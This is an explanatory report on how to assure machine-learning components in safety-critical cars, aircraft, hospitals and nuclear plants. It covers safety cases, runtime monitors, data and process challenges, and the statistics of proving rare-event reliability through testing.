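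There is some evidence that linking a model to hazards improves it. Habli and colleagues describe a system that recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. The original model would have made a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians who treated the same patients. A team followed AMLAS, changed the training formula to penalize large dose changes, gave the model information about relative dose changes, and retrained it. The rate fell to 8%, a big improvement on a problem that an average performance score could easily hide. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and the comparison doesn't show whether patients would have done better.

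Other teams have applied AMLAS to automatic emergency braking for pedestrians and to satellite detection of wildfires. Paterson and colleagues treat such studies as some evidence that the method is applicable, which is much weaker than evidence that it prevents accidents. They also list basic open questions, including how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements in terms of safety.

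### The BIG argument: from the model to the people around it

AMLAS covers a single component, and a detector that meets all its requirements can still be part of an unsafe service. The Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument of Habli and colleagues puts the model's safety case inside a larger one. Above the model's safety case is an argument that the whole system is safe enough throughout its life, both within its intended operating conditions and outside them. Above that is an ethical argument, whose main claim is that the benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected.

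One of their examples, from intensive care, shows why the system argument has to include how people really work. The written procedure requires nurses to have a prescription before they give an intravenous drug. In an emergency, a nurse may start on a doctor's spoken instruction, on the understanding that the prescription will follow. Software that refuses to proceed without an electronic prescription could calculate every dose correctly and still delay treatment, a problem that no test of the dosing model would reveal.

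The ethical argument covers trade-offs that engineers often leave unstated. A driverless taxi service might reduce deaths overall but put cyclists, who may never ride in its cars, at greater risk. The BIG argument would require the company to justify this distribution of risk and to reject any arrangement in which some people bear risk without benefit. A release board already takes a position on such questions of justice when it chooses the cities and accepts the residual risk, so it cannot avoid them, even if it may be a poor place to settle them.

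The wider claim is harder to support than a claim about a detector. Habli and colleagues concede that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. They also include a separate argument for general-purpose models, such as large language models, but say research on such arguments is still at an early stage. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) notes that these models are already entering clinical assistants and software that explains an autonomous car's decisions. Their development can be too complex for methods built around one specific use. For instance, a hospital that buys access to a language model can't write requirements for training data that the supplier collected years earlier.

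### Assurance uncertainty

Burton and colleagues, who examined what the 4+1 principles lack when engineers apply them to AI, use the term assurance uncertainty for doubt about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. This is different from an estimate of how often the system fails. A detector that misses one sign in 1,000, on strong evidence, may be a better choice than one that appears to miss one in 10,000 on evidence from the wrong country. The gaps that Burton and colleagues identify are easy to find in the stop-sign example:

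| Gap | In the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| The specification is incomplete. | The test conditions include rain and fog but not snow, and nobody can list every way a sign might look. |
| Engineers cannot trace a risk target to a model metric. | No calculation leads from an acceptable number of collisions to a mean average precision of 0.90. |
| Errors remain, and nobody knows what triggers them. | The detector misses some frames, and engineers may not know what those frames have in common. |

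The average share of frames in which a detector finds a sign does not show whether it misses some signs entirely. At 40 mph, a car covers the last 80 metres before a sign in about 4.5 seconds, so a camera that takes 30 frames a second gives the detector about 134 chances to find it. If the detector misses 5% of frames at random, it will practically never miss a whole sign. But a detector with the same score would be dangerous if its misses clustered on certain signs, such as those behind leaves, because it could miss one sign in twenty in every frame. The company could require 95% for every individual sign, but it would then need to test every kind of sign and obstruction, which brings back the problem of the incomplete specification.

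The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why errors tend to cluster. Training usually minimises the average error, so a model can improve on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Models also learn accidental patterns. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The National Academies recommend dividing the operating domain into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, with the strictest targets where an error would do the most harm. They conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.

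### Designing the system so that little depends on the model

Even if engineers can't fully understand a model or remove its errors, they can still reduce the harm those errors do. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) takes this as its main idea. It proposes surrounding the model with simpler components, some of them conventional software that engineers can understand and verify, so that safety depends on the model as little as possible. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which tries to make the AI itself worthy of trust.

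The most direct method is a runtime monitor, which Habli and colleagues call a guard. This separate component checks the AI during operation and can trigger a safe response. In their example, a drone uses AI to stabilise its flight, and a monitor can limit the AI's commands so that the propellers never receive a sudden large change of direction. Engineers can write and verify this limit without understanding the network. In other designs, the monitor measures the AI's performance and, if it falls too low, switches to a conventional function, which is usually less adaptable.

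Engineers can also use diversity, for instance by comparing the outputs of components that use different sensors or designs. They can add layers of defence, as in a nuclear reactor, which has a control system for normal operation, a separate protection system that shuts it down if control fails, and physical containment in case the shutdown is not enough. Bloomfield and Rushby also propose "micro-ODDs", small parts of the operational design domain in which the task is narrow enough for a simpler model and a more thorough argument.

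How much a monitor helps depends on whether it fails at the same moments as the model. Suppose a model misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a monitor that looks for pedestrians separately also misses one in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But dark coats and heavy rain make detection harder for both. If the monitor misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the model misses, both will fail once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often.

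| In a million encounters | Independent failures | Monitor misses a tenth of the model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss the pedestrian | 1 | 100 |
| Only the model misses | 999 | 900 |
| Only the monitor misses | 999 | 900 |
| Neither misses | 998,001 | 998,100 |

In both columns, the model and the monitor each miss 1,000 pedestrians. A company that tests them separately will get the same results either way, so it can't tell which column describes its car. To find out, it has to look at what the monitor does when the model fails. By the rule of 3/*n*, the monitor would have to catch 30 such failures in a row to support a claim that it misses fewer than a tenth of them, which takes about 30,000 encounters. To support a claim that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, it would have to catch 3,000 in a row, which takes about three million encounters.

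Bloomfield and Rushby call it "simplistic" to claim that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together only once in 100 million. They don't think anyone can feasibly validate the independence this requires. That is a good reason to distrust a safety case that simply multiplies the two rates, but not to leave out the monitor, because even in the worse column the car misses a pedestrian only a tenth as often as the model would alone.

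### Arguments written to persuade

The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, even though the aircraft had a safety case. The review that followed showed how a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. The risk is inherent in the method, because the company that wants to release a system usually also writes its safety case, and people tend to interpret evidence as confirming what they already believe.

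Measures of confidence don't solve this, since a company can manipulate them too. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one measure that counts how many of the identified defeaters the developers have resolved. A developer who has resolved four out of five could add fifteen trivial ones, resolve them all, and report 19 out of 20, even if the unresolved one is that the car can't detect pedestrians in the rain. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes that developers record how severe each defeater is and why they dismissed it, so that a reviewer can check their reasoning.

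Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a more adversarial remedy, a counter-case that argues that the system is *not* safe. To help critics who don't know where to start, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies the doubts found in public safety cases, although nobody had yet tested the classification with users. Language models can now suggest objections too. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) tries to automate judging whether those suggestions are any good, using safety cases for an adaptive cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider. In earlier work on the cruise control, two safety experts had reviewed the suggestions by hand. These tools should make objections easier to produce, but they only help if someone with the power to stop the release has to take the objections seriously.

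A harder criticism is that there is no robust evidence that safety cases are effective as a regulatory approach. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that organisations adopt safety cases because they seem sensible. This is awkward for the system perspective because Adler and Klaes criticise process standards on similar grounds, that nobody has measured how effective the standards' methods are. The best reply is that an explicit argument at least makes weak points easier to find. The critic in the stop-sign example needed only the 80-metre figure and a speed limit to show that the claim was false.

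### Monitors that also have to see

The drone's monitor is easy to verify because it only compares a command with a fixed limit. A driverless car's monitor usually has to identify what is on the road, which requires cameras or other sensors and, in most cases, machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. A monitor that relied on those predictions would have failed along with the planner.

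Other kinds of monitor have the same weakness. A car that should operate only in good weather needs a fog detector, which may itself be a learned model that makes errors. The National Academies also doubt that detectors for novel objects can be perfect. A network trained to tell cars from lorries learns only the features that separate them, so it may represent a strange new vehicle as an ordinary car and raise no alarm. Engineers can test such a detector on unusual objects they already know about, but they can't check before deployment whether these resemble the new objects the car will encounter. A monitor also often can't check whether an image classifier is right, because the correct answer isn't available during a drive.

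Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many monitors will need machine learning, and try to reduce how much trust it requires. One way is to give the monitor an easier task, such as detecting a solid object in the car's path without having to decide whether it is a bicycle or a pedestrian. In Tempe, a monitor like this would have had several seconds to act. Its drawback is that it would brake for harmless objects more often. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because they feared false alarms.

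The car can also act on its own uncertainty. If it can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies would have it slow down to get a better look and leave a wide margin if the object might move. This seems more promising than hoping for a perfect detector, but it works only if the system detects its own uncertainty. It would not slow the car if the model confidently mistook a pedestrian for a shadow.

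### Functions without a safe fallback

A monitor that detects a failure also needs a safe fallback. Some functions have an easy one. If the helicopter weight estimator fails, the crew can go back to adding up pessimistic figures for fuel and payload. A car's usual last resort is to brake hard, a crude response that may cause a rear-end collision. Even a gentle stop can be dangerous in the wrong place, as when Waymo's cars stalled at San Francisco junctions during the power failure. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and a patient with sepsis still needs treatment after the software has switched itself off.

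Developers can respond by providing a fallback, such as a conventional controller that flies the aircraft less efficiently but safely, or a clinician who makes the final decision on each dose. A human fallback can fail because, as Habli and colleagues note, people may rely too much on AI or work in a hospital where they don't feel free to disagree with it. Developers can also restrict where the system operates, for example to roads that have a safe place to stop.

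If none of this is possible, the safety case has to rest on the model itself, and the developer needs direct evidence that the model rarely fails. The central problem is then that model metrics have no established link to risk. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby treat dependability and trustworthiness as the ends of a spectrum, and they expect many systems to need both. A drone with a simple limit on its commands can tolerate a fairly unreliable model. A driverless car on a fast road has no equally simple monitor, so its developer needs much more evidence that the car perceives the road well.

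## How process-related and system-related challenges differ

System-related challenges come from properties of the system or its environment, while process-related challenges arise in the work of building, checking, approving or maintaining the system. Suppose a company can't show that its driverless cars detect cyclists at night. The challenge is system-related if the camera records too little light for any model to find a cyclist in a dark jacket. It is process-related if the detector works well but nobody recorded which version of it the engineers tested. With better records, the company would know which version it tested, but the camera would still miss the cyclist.

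The labels "process-related" and "system-related" follow the older distinction between certifying a process and certifying a product. Reviews of AI assurance don't use them as a pair, and each review groups the difficulties differently. The nearest match is *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), an interview and survey study that does not focus on safety-critical sectors. Its themes include "technical and model-related difficulties" and "lack of mature process", but also gaps in infrastructure, scarce resources and poor access to information. Some of these are hard to assign to one category. For instance, a company with no system for monitoring a deployed model has a gap in its process and also knows less about how the model behaves.

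British nuclear regulation separates the two sources of confidence. To justify a computer-based system, a licensee must show "production excellence", meaning good practice from the first specification to the commissioned system, and provide "independent confidence building measures", a separate assessment of whether the system is fit for purpose. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the London consultancy wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains why both are difficult for AI. AI developers have few settled practices to comply with, and any list of good practices may soon be out of date. Independent assessors can often do little more with a trained model than feed it inputs and check the outputs. With ordinary software, they can test values near each limit and infer what happens in between, but a trained model may fail on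 an input between two it handled correctly.

### How the reviews sort the difficulties

In *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) reviewed work on automated driving and DevOps, a way of working in which teams develop, release and monitor software in short, repeated cycles. They searched three research databases and Google Scholar for papers that mention safety, automated driving, DevOps (or MLOps, its machine-learning counterpart) and either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. They did not restrict the publication date, and the earliest paper they identified dates from 2015. They also read the safety self-assessments or safety pages of 28 companies listed by the US road safety regulator.

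The difficulties were sorted into 11 clusters. These include the separation of safety experts from software teams, updates to requirements, safety analysis, software architecture, verification and validation, operation, safety arguments, certification, and change impact analysis (working out which requirements, tests and safety claims a modification affects).

Nouri and colleagues followed the structure of ISO 26262 when they formed these clusters, and their search required papers to mention that standard or its companion. Most of the clusters are activities, but this doesn't show that the difficulties are mostly process-related, because system-related challenges are grouped under the activity in which engineers encounter them. For example, verification is hard partly because a car can encounter more rare situations than anyone can test, and operation is hard partly because conditions change.

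Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, cover a wider field that includes hospitals and railways but also retail and the detection of phishing. Their search of six databases found 2,590 records, and after removing duplicates they screened 2,131 titles and abstracts. They read 455 papers in full and kept 29, then added 11 by following citations and four from recent conferences, for a total of 44. They grouped the studies by the mechanism each proposes:

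- monitoring and runtime assurance
- audit and compliance
- integration of controls into the development lifecycle
- traceability and provenance (records of where data and models came from)
- checks on data before training

The boundaries of this field are hard to draw. When two of the reviewers independently judged which full papers to include, their agreement was only 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the conflicts by discussion. Many of the 44 studies propose an architecture or a prototype, but fewer test it in realistic production over a long period, so the review is better evidence of what engineers have proposed than of what works.

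Earlier surveys focused more on the model. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a 2021 white paper from a certification working group in Toulouse, listed seven challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality, explainability, robustness and verifiability. None concerns staff, suppliers or keeping documents up to date. A systematic review by Silva Neto and colleagues in *IEEE Access*, covering work up to August 2022, divided the field into five approaches. Four concern the system: black-box testing, safety envelopes around the AI, fail-safe design, and analysis of the model's inner workings. The fifth is an assurance process throughout the system's life.

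The numbers of process-related and system-related categories are poor evidence of which kind of challenge matters more, because the reviews searched for different things. There may still be a trend from concerns about models to concerns about organisations, since more of these systems are now in service and need maintaining.

### What practitioners describe

For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the 16 worked on automotive and safety-critical AI. One engineer described misplaced lane markings in the labels for lidar data (three-dimensional scans made with laser light). Automatic checks can't detect such an error, and there are too many labels for people to inspect. The team therefore trains a model on the data, looks for sequences where the model's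 error is unusually high, and has people rework the labels in those sequences.

Using a model to check the labels it was trained on finds mistakes on a scale that human reviewers could not match, but the model can miss errors it has learned from those labels. If the people who label images always overlook wheelchair users, the model will learn to overlook them too. Its error on those images will be low, so the check will not flag them. Several interviewees insisted on keeping human checks for reasons like this.

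Gopinath and colleagues also heard that nobody owns the chain connecting the data sources, models and checks that individual teams own. A defect can then pass through several stages that each look correct. This matters most for cars in which one large network turns camera images directly into driving commands. When such a car steers wrongly, engineers can't easily tell whether the image, the training data or the model caused the error, so they have to find out by experiment.

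Researchers have written much less about this early work on data than about deployment. When Nirujan and colleagues mapped their studies to stages of development, they counted deployment 34 times and data labelling once. They had searched for operational controls, which partly explains the imbalance. Still, a company relying on this literature would find plenty of advice on monitoring a deployed model and very little on checking the labels used to train it.

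For their Gothenburg master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) studied how carmakers apply ISO/PAS 8800. They interviewed 12 practitioners and researchers with a median of 25 years in industry, and asked six more to evaluate their guidance. Some interviewees knew the specification, but the thesis found no formal application of it in their organisations. The law doesn't require companies to comply, and early adopters may have to redo their work when the requirements change, but the specification needs industry experience to mature.

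Compliance problems came up throughout development, from the first requirements to the finished vehicle. Some standards required things that made little sense for software, such as a comprehensive analysis of failure modes in a program that may have millions of them. The interviewees described shortcuts in response, and even false claims of compliance. A dozen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but it is a serious problem for anyone who judges a release by its records, because the records may describe work that nobody did.

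### Nine challenges compared

The table combines the difficulties from these reviews and interviews. The evidence column is the most useful because audits can't replace tests of the system, or vice versa. For example, a good test result can't show that the company will keep its records current.

| Challenge | Kind | Cause | Who can act on it | Evidence that would settle it | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
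| Specification | Mainly system | Nobody can fully describe the task or the conditions of use. | Safety engineers; operators who can narrow the use | Nothing settles it for an open environment; for a narrow use, a justified list of conditions | At release, and after each surprise in service |
| Data | Both | Dangerous events are rare or leave no record; teams also make labelling errors. | Data teams and whoever owns the missing records | A comparison with an independent record of real conditions | Mostly at release |
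| Opacity | System | Training sets the model's numbers, so no designer can explain each one. | Developers, by choosing a simpler model; researchers | Explanations that correctly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs | At release, and when investigating a failure |
| Robustness | System | Small input changes can cause large output changes. | Model developers and system designers | Proofs or tests over a range of disturbances that matches real use | Mostly at release |
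| Distribution shift | System | The conditions of use move away from the training and test data. | Operators, who see the change; developers, who can respond | Recent data from the place of use, with correct answers | Afterwards |
| Toolchain | Process | Tools that prepare data, build software or convert models can introduce errors. | Developers and tool suppliers | A comparison of the deployed model with the tested one | At release, and at every update |
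| Evidence upkeep | Process | The system or its surroundings change faster than people revise the safety case. | Managers who assign owners and time | A current link from each safety claim to the version and conditions in use | Afterwards |
| Competence | Process | Few people understand the AI, safety engineering and the application. | Employers and regulators | Assessment on realistic tasks, including spotting wrong outputs | At release and afterwards |
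| Supplier access | Process | A supplier withholds or never kept records of its data and training. | Buyers, through contracts; suppliers | Records of the data's origin, and notice of every model change | At release, and when the supplier changes the model |

How some rows are classified depends on circumstances. Access to a supplier's records is process-related because a contract can often secure it. But if the supplier never recorded where its training data came from, a contract cannot recover that information. Adelard warns that a model trained on data of unknown origin could contain a backdoor, accidental or deliberate, that makes it misbehave under particular conditions. It still considers third-party models justifiable for many uses, especially low-hazard ones, if the buyer fine-tunes them on suitable data and has enough information about the original training data to judge its relevance.

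Securing competence also takes more than a training budget. Adelard wants nuclear operators to understand data, AI and its typical failures, and to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools, so that they can judge the AI's output. An operator who relies on the AI every day will get less practice at the task, so the employer would have to provide other ways to keep up the skill.

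For every row, the table lists the evidence to look for but not how much of it is enough. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) notes that concerns arise at different stages of an AI system's life and call for different methods, and that developers also need a procedure for judging whether the resulting evidence is conclusive. Burton and colleagues use the term "assurance uncertainty" for doubt about whether the evidence is enough.

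### How an incomplete specification becomes a gap in the data

Many challenges change from one kind to the other as the work proceeds. For example, a nuclear site might want a robot vehicle that stops for people. The requirement is to "detect people", but the engineers can't list every posture, item of clothing or obstruction. Adelard points out that if engineers could state the correct output for every input, they could probably do the job without AI. So they collect labelled images instead, and those images become the working specification.

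The data team now fills the gaps in the requirement, often without noticing. It photographs people walking and standing, because they are easy to find, but nobody kneeling beside a pipe. An unavoidable limit of the specification has caused a flaw in the dataset, which looks like a process-related challenge that is clearly the data team's fault.

Testing may not reveal the flaw. Engineers often split one collection of images into a training set and a test set, so neither contains a kneeling person. The detector can then score 99.9% without being tested on one. Adelard notes more generally that such a test shows how well the model fits the data, but can't expose a deficiency that both sets share. When the robot fails to stop for a kneeling worker, the incident report may well describe a system-related challenge, a detector that isn't robust to unusual postures.

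Gopinath and colleagues report a much worse gap. A company that analyses data from vehicle fleets wanted to learn from crashes, but severe crashes destroy the recording hardware. According to the product owner, the dataset lacked the most important 10% of crashes, which accounted for 95% of the fatal accidents. Suppose the company has records of 10,000 crashes, so that about 1,100 are missing, and that 200 of all these crashes were fatal. The company would have data on only ten of the fatal crashes. It would estimate from its records that one crash in 1,000 is fatal, when the true figure is about one in 56.

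More crashes from the same recorders would not help, because the recorders would still miss the crashes that destroy them. The company needs another source, such as police reports or a recorder that survives the impact. Simulation can help with gaps that engineers already know about. One interviewee used artificial scenarios for rare cases, and another trusted synthetic depth measurements more than real outdoor ones. But a third warned that synthetic examples generated from a few real ones tend to cluster around them, so the dataset grows without improving coverage of the cases that need it.

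### How distribution shift becomes out-of-date evidence

A change in the conditions where a model is used can also lead to a maintenance failure. For example, a hospital that uses a model to flag bleeding on brain scans might replace its scanner with one that produces images with slightly different contrast, causing the model to miss more bleeds. The model has not changed, but nobody has updated the claim in its safety case that the hospital's images resemble the test images.

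Nirujan and colleagues note that a model's performance can decline while the usual measures of software health, such as processor and memory use, stay normal. To notice the decline, the hospital must compare the model's output with correct diagnoses, which may arrive late or never. In other clinical uses, a correct warning can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event, leaving no evidence that the warning was correct.

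From March, the hospital also has a process-related challenge, because it bought a new scanner without checking which safety claims depended on the old one. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) distinguishes static assurance before deployment, dynamic assurance that the system still meets its requirements in operation, and evolution-time assurance after modifications. The hospital's static evidence may have been excellent, but the hospital had no dynamic check that this evidence still applied. If it retrains the model, it will also need evidence about the new version.

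Adelard observes that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the resulting model, so almost any change to the data or the training process is likely to require complete revalidation. The safety case also needs revision. Nouri and colleagues cite an estimate that updating it for a bug fix may take up to two weeks, and longer for a new feature or a wider operational design domain. By contrast, one driverless car company credited its testing tools with letting it update its software within two days. If a company makes one change a week and its only safety team needs two weeks to revise the case for each, the team will be five changes behind after ten weeks.

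Controls that protect a certified system by limiting changes can also make it harder to learn how the system performs. *When Continuous Delivery Is Not an Option* (2025) describes a company whose automation systems run in safety-critical facilities. Verifying an installation on site involves the software, the machinery and outside auditors, and customers have limited interest in new features once they have a certified system. The company has given up on frequent releases, and the same obstacles to delivery limit how much operating data and feedback it can collect.

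### What more rigour can remove

Some of these challenges disappear if a company works more carefully. It can keep test data out of training, record every version, compare the converted model with the original, and make someone responsible for the whole chain from data to decision. It can also simplify its products. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld recommend selling fewer variants of a vehicle, because each combination of hardware and software adds to the testing. Ten independent yes-or-no options produce 1,024 combinations, and removing four of the options leaves 64.

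Rigour can reduce problems with data and competence, but only up to a point. Careful reviewers can correct labels, check for known gaps and train operators, but they can't collect examples of situations nobody has thought of or know which unfamiliar objects will appear on the road next year. The National Academies also warn that some safety problems are discovered only once a system is in use.

A more rigorous process, such as one with more reviewers, can expose an incomplete specification, an opaque model or its remaining errors, but can't remove these problems. Because retraining a model to correct one error is likely to introduce others, Adelard considers it effectively impossible to eliminate every error. It concludes that AI components can't currently be as reliable as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications.

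A developer's rigour also cannot settle how many failures are acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) criticises current AI standards as almost exclusively process-based and proposes standards for what a system must demonstrably be able to do before deployment. These would need an acceptable failure rate. The paper says that the public should help determine this rate and that no major jurisdiction has yet taken the regulatory action to set one.

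Exposing a challenge is still worthwhile because people can often change the system or its use even if they can't perfect the model. For example, the nuclear site could keep people out of the robot's area, and the hospital could have a radiologist read every scan from the new machine. British nuclear law also requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so an imperfect AI may be justified if it removes a greater danger. Using a robot that sometimes fails but can be recovered safely may be better than sending a worker into radiation.

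More rigour also creates more maintenance work, which its advocates tend to understate. Someone has to check every additional test, dataset record and safety claim after a change, so a more thorough safety case can go out of date sooner. Nouri and colleagues collect many proposals for reducing this burden, including modular safety cases and automatic links between requirements and tests. These seem sensible, but developers don't readily adopt tools that disrupt their work. Nirujan and colleagues cite an analysis of 53,925 open-source repositories in which lightweight tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for checking models after deployment or monitoring drift. Open-source projects are a weak guide to aircraft or medical companies, which have stronger reasons to do this work, but rebuilding a development pipeline is a burden for those companies too.

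Adelard therefore recommends considering during development whether anyone can maintain the AI's justification. It suggests that this may be feasible only where very few updates or changes in the system's surroundings are expected. A model that monitors one type of pump in a stable plant might qualify. A driverless taxi fleet gets frequent software releases and drives on streets that other people alter without telling the company, so its developer has to plan from the start how to keep the evidence up to date.

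## Whether testing before release can show enough

For the events that matter most in cars and aircraft, showing safety usually takes more testing than anyone can do before release. Test driving, for example, can show that a driverless car is fairly safe only if the car drives far enough without a fatal crash.

### The arithmetic of rare events

If harmful events happen at random, at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). A car that causes on average one fatal crash per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without one, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence that its rate is lower. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is below *r*, the developer must drive it without a harmful event far enough that a car with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *n* = (ln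 20)/*r*, or about 3/*r*.

To support a claim of at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a car must drive 300 million miles without one. If one fatal crash occurs during the test, the car needs about 474 million miles to support the same claim. For one failure per billion hours, the aviation limit for catastrophic failures, the test must run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure.

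Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report from 2016, applied this reasoning to American roads, using the human rates for 2013. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to match the human death rate with a clean record. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers would take the same fleet about 500 years:

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
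|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than this, if no event occurs in testing | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is 20% better than the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers an aircraft system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives few inputs. At a tenth of a second per test, checking a system that receives one input a month would take 16 days, but checking a flight-control system, which receives ten or more inputs a second,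 would take over a million years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend the strictness of the aviation limit in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a critical system that fails at a rate of once per billion hours still has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems.

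Developers also fix the faults they find, which should make the system safer than its test record suggests. But the faults that show up most often get fixed first, so each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.7, while the total testing time grew by a factor of nearly 12. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

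### What earlier evidence adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, because they have analysed the design, checked the data and perhaps built similar products. They can use Bayesian statistics to include this knowledge, starting from a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it with the test results.

When failures are rare, an observer's prior belief about a system's reliability matters a great deal. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no knowledge and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To justify an even chance of a million failure-free hours after the same test, the observer must essentially have expected that level of reliability before the test began.

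Experts can rarely state a complete prior belief. An engineer might be 90% sure that a car causes at most one fatal crash per billion miles, but have no idea how high the rate could be if that is wrong. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) accept that assurance will continue to depend on such judgements and look for cautious ways to use them. Conservative Bayesian inference takes the part of the belief that the expert can state and fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the system.

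Suppose the car must cause no more than *p* = 1 fatal crash per 100 million miles, and the engineer is confident to degree *θ* that its rate is at most *ε* = 1 per billion. The least favourable assumption is that the car's rate is exactly *ε* if the engineer is right and just above *p* if not, because a car that only just fails the requirement is the hardest to expose by testing. After *n* clean miles, the confidence that the car meets the requirement is at least

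*θ*e^(−*εn*) / (*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)).

| Engineer's confidence before the test | Clean miles needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327 million |
| 80% | 173 million |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 95% | None |

A well-founded prior belief can therefore reduce the test driving needed by hundreds of millions of miles, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief rather than the test. A prior belief of 50% does not reduce the 300 million miles given by the simple calculation.

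It is hard to justify a belief of 90%. One argument is that the company's development process has always worked before. If a process has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes give 90%. But success here means that each of the eight earlier cars had a true rate below one per billion miles, and showing this by driving would take three billion clean miles per car.

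### Why a new version weakens the old evidence

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. In a December 2025 mailing-list exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini points out that the mileage argument also assumes that the pattern of use, such as the roads and traffic, doesn't change. A company that regularly updates its software meets neither condition.

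A fleet might drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash while running ten successive versions of its software, each for 30 million miles. Taken alone, the newest version's record supports only the claim that it has no more than one fatal crash per ten million miles. To claim a lower rate, the company has to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old ones. If it is 95% sure that the old version met the requirement and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, it can claim only 85% confidence that the new one meets the requirement, because the two doubts may add up.

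Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do. They see no way to become confident that a fix has introduced no new fault except to run the software for a long time afterwards. The side effects of retraining make this problem worse for trained models.

### Ways round the limit

Most miles are uneventful, so developers can save time by testing only dangerous situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in 100,000 miles. If the car kills no more than one in 1,000 of these pedestrians, this situation causes at most one death per 100 million miles. Showing this would take about 3,000 test runs without a fatal collision, instead of 300 million miles of ordinary driving. But the developer has to know how often the situation occurs, and the test runs have to vary as much as real encounters do. To claim that the car is safe overall, the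 developer also needs a list of every other dangerous situation.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests its car in scenarios where another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light at speed. The company collects scenarios from human crashes and near-crashes, its own test driving and expert knowledge. It compares the car with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is looking at the danger. The car must do about as well or better in each group of similar scenarios, so that a good average can't hide a weakness with, say, cyclists. The method doesn't weight scenarios by how often they occur, so the results don't give a crash rate. The tests also leave out sensor failures and conflicts that the car starts, which Waymo has to examine in other ways.

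The company wants results within several weeks of choosing a new software version, so it runs most scenarios in simulation. Engineers stage conflicts on a test track, record what the sensors detect, and replay the recordings to the new software. They increasingly generate the sensor data artificially, especially for situations that are hard to stage. They then check the simulated results against runs on the track.

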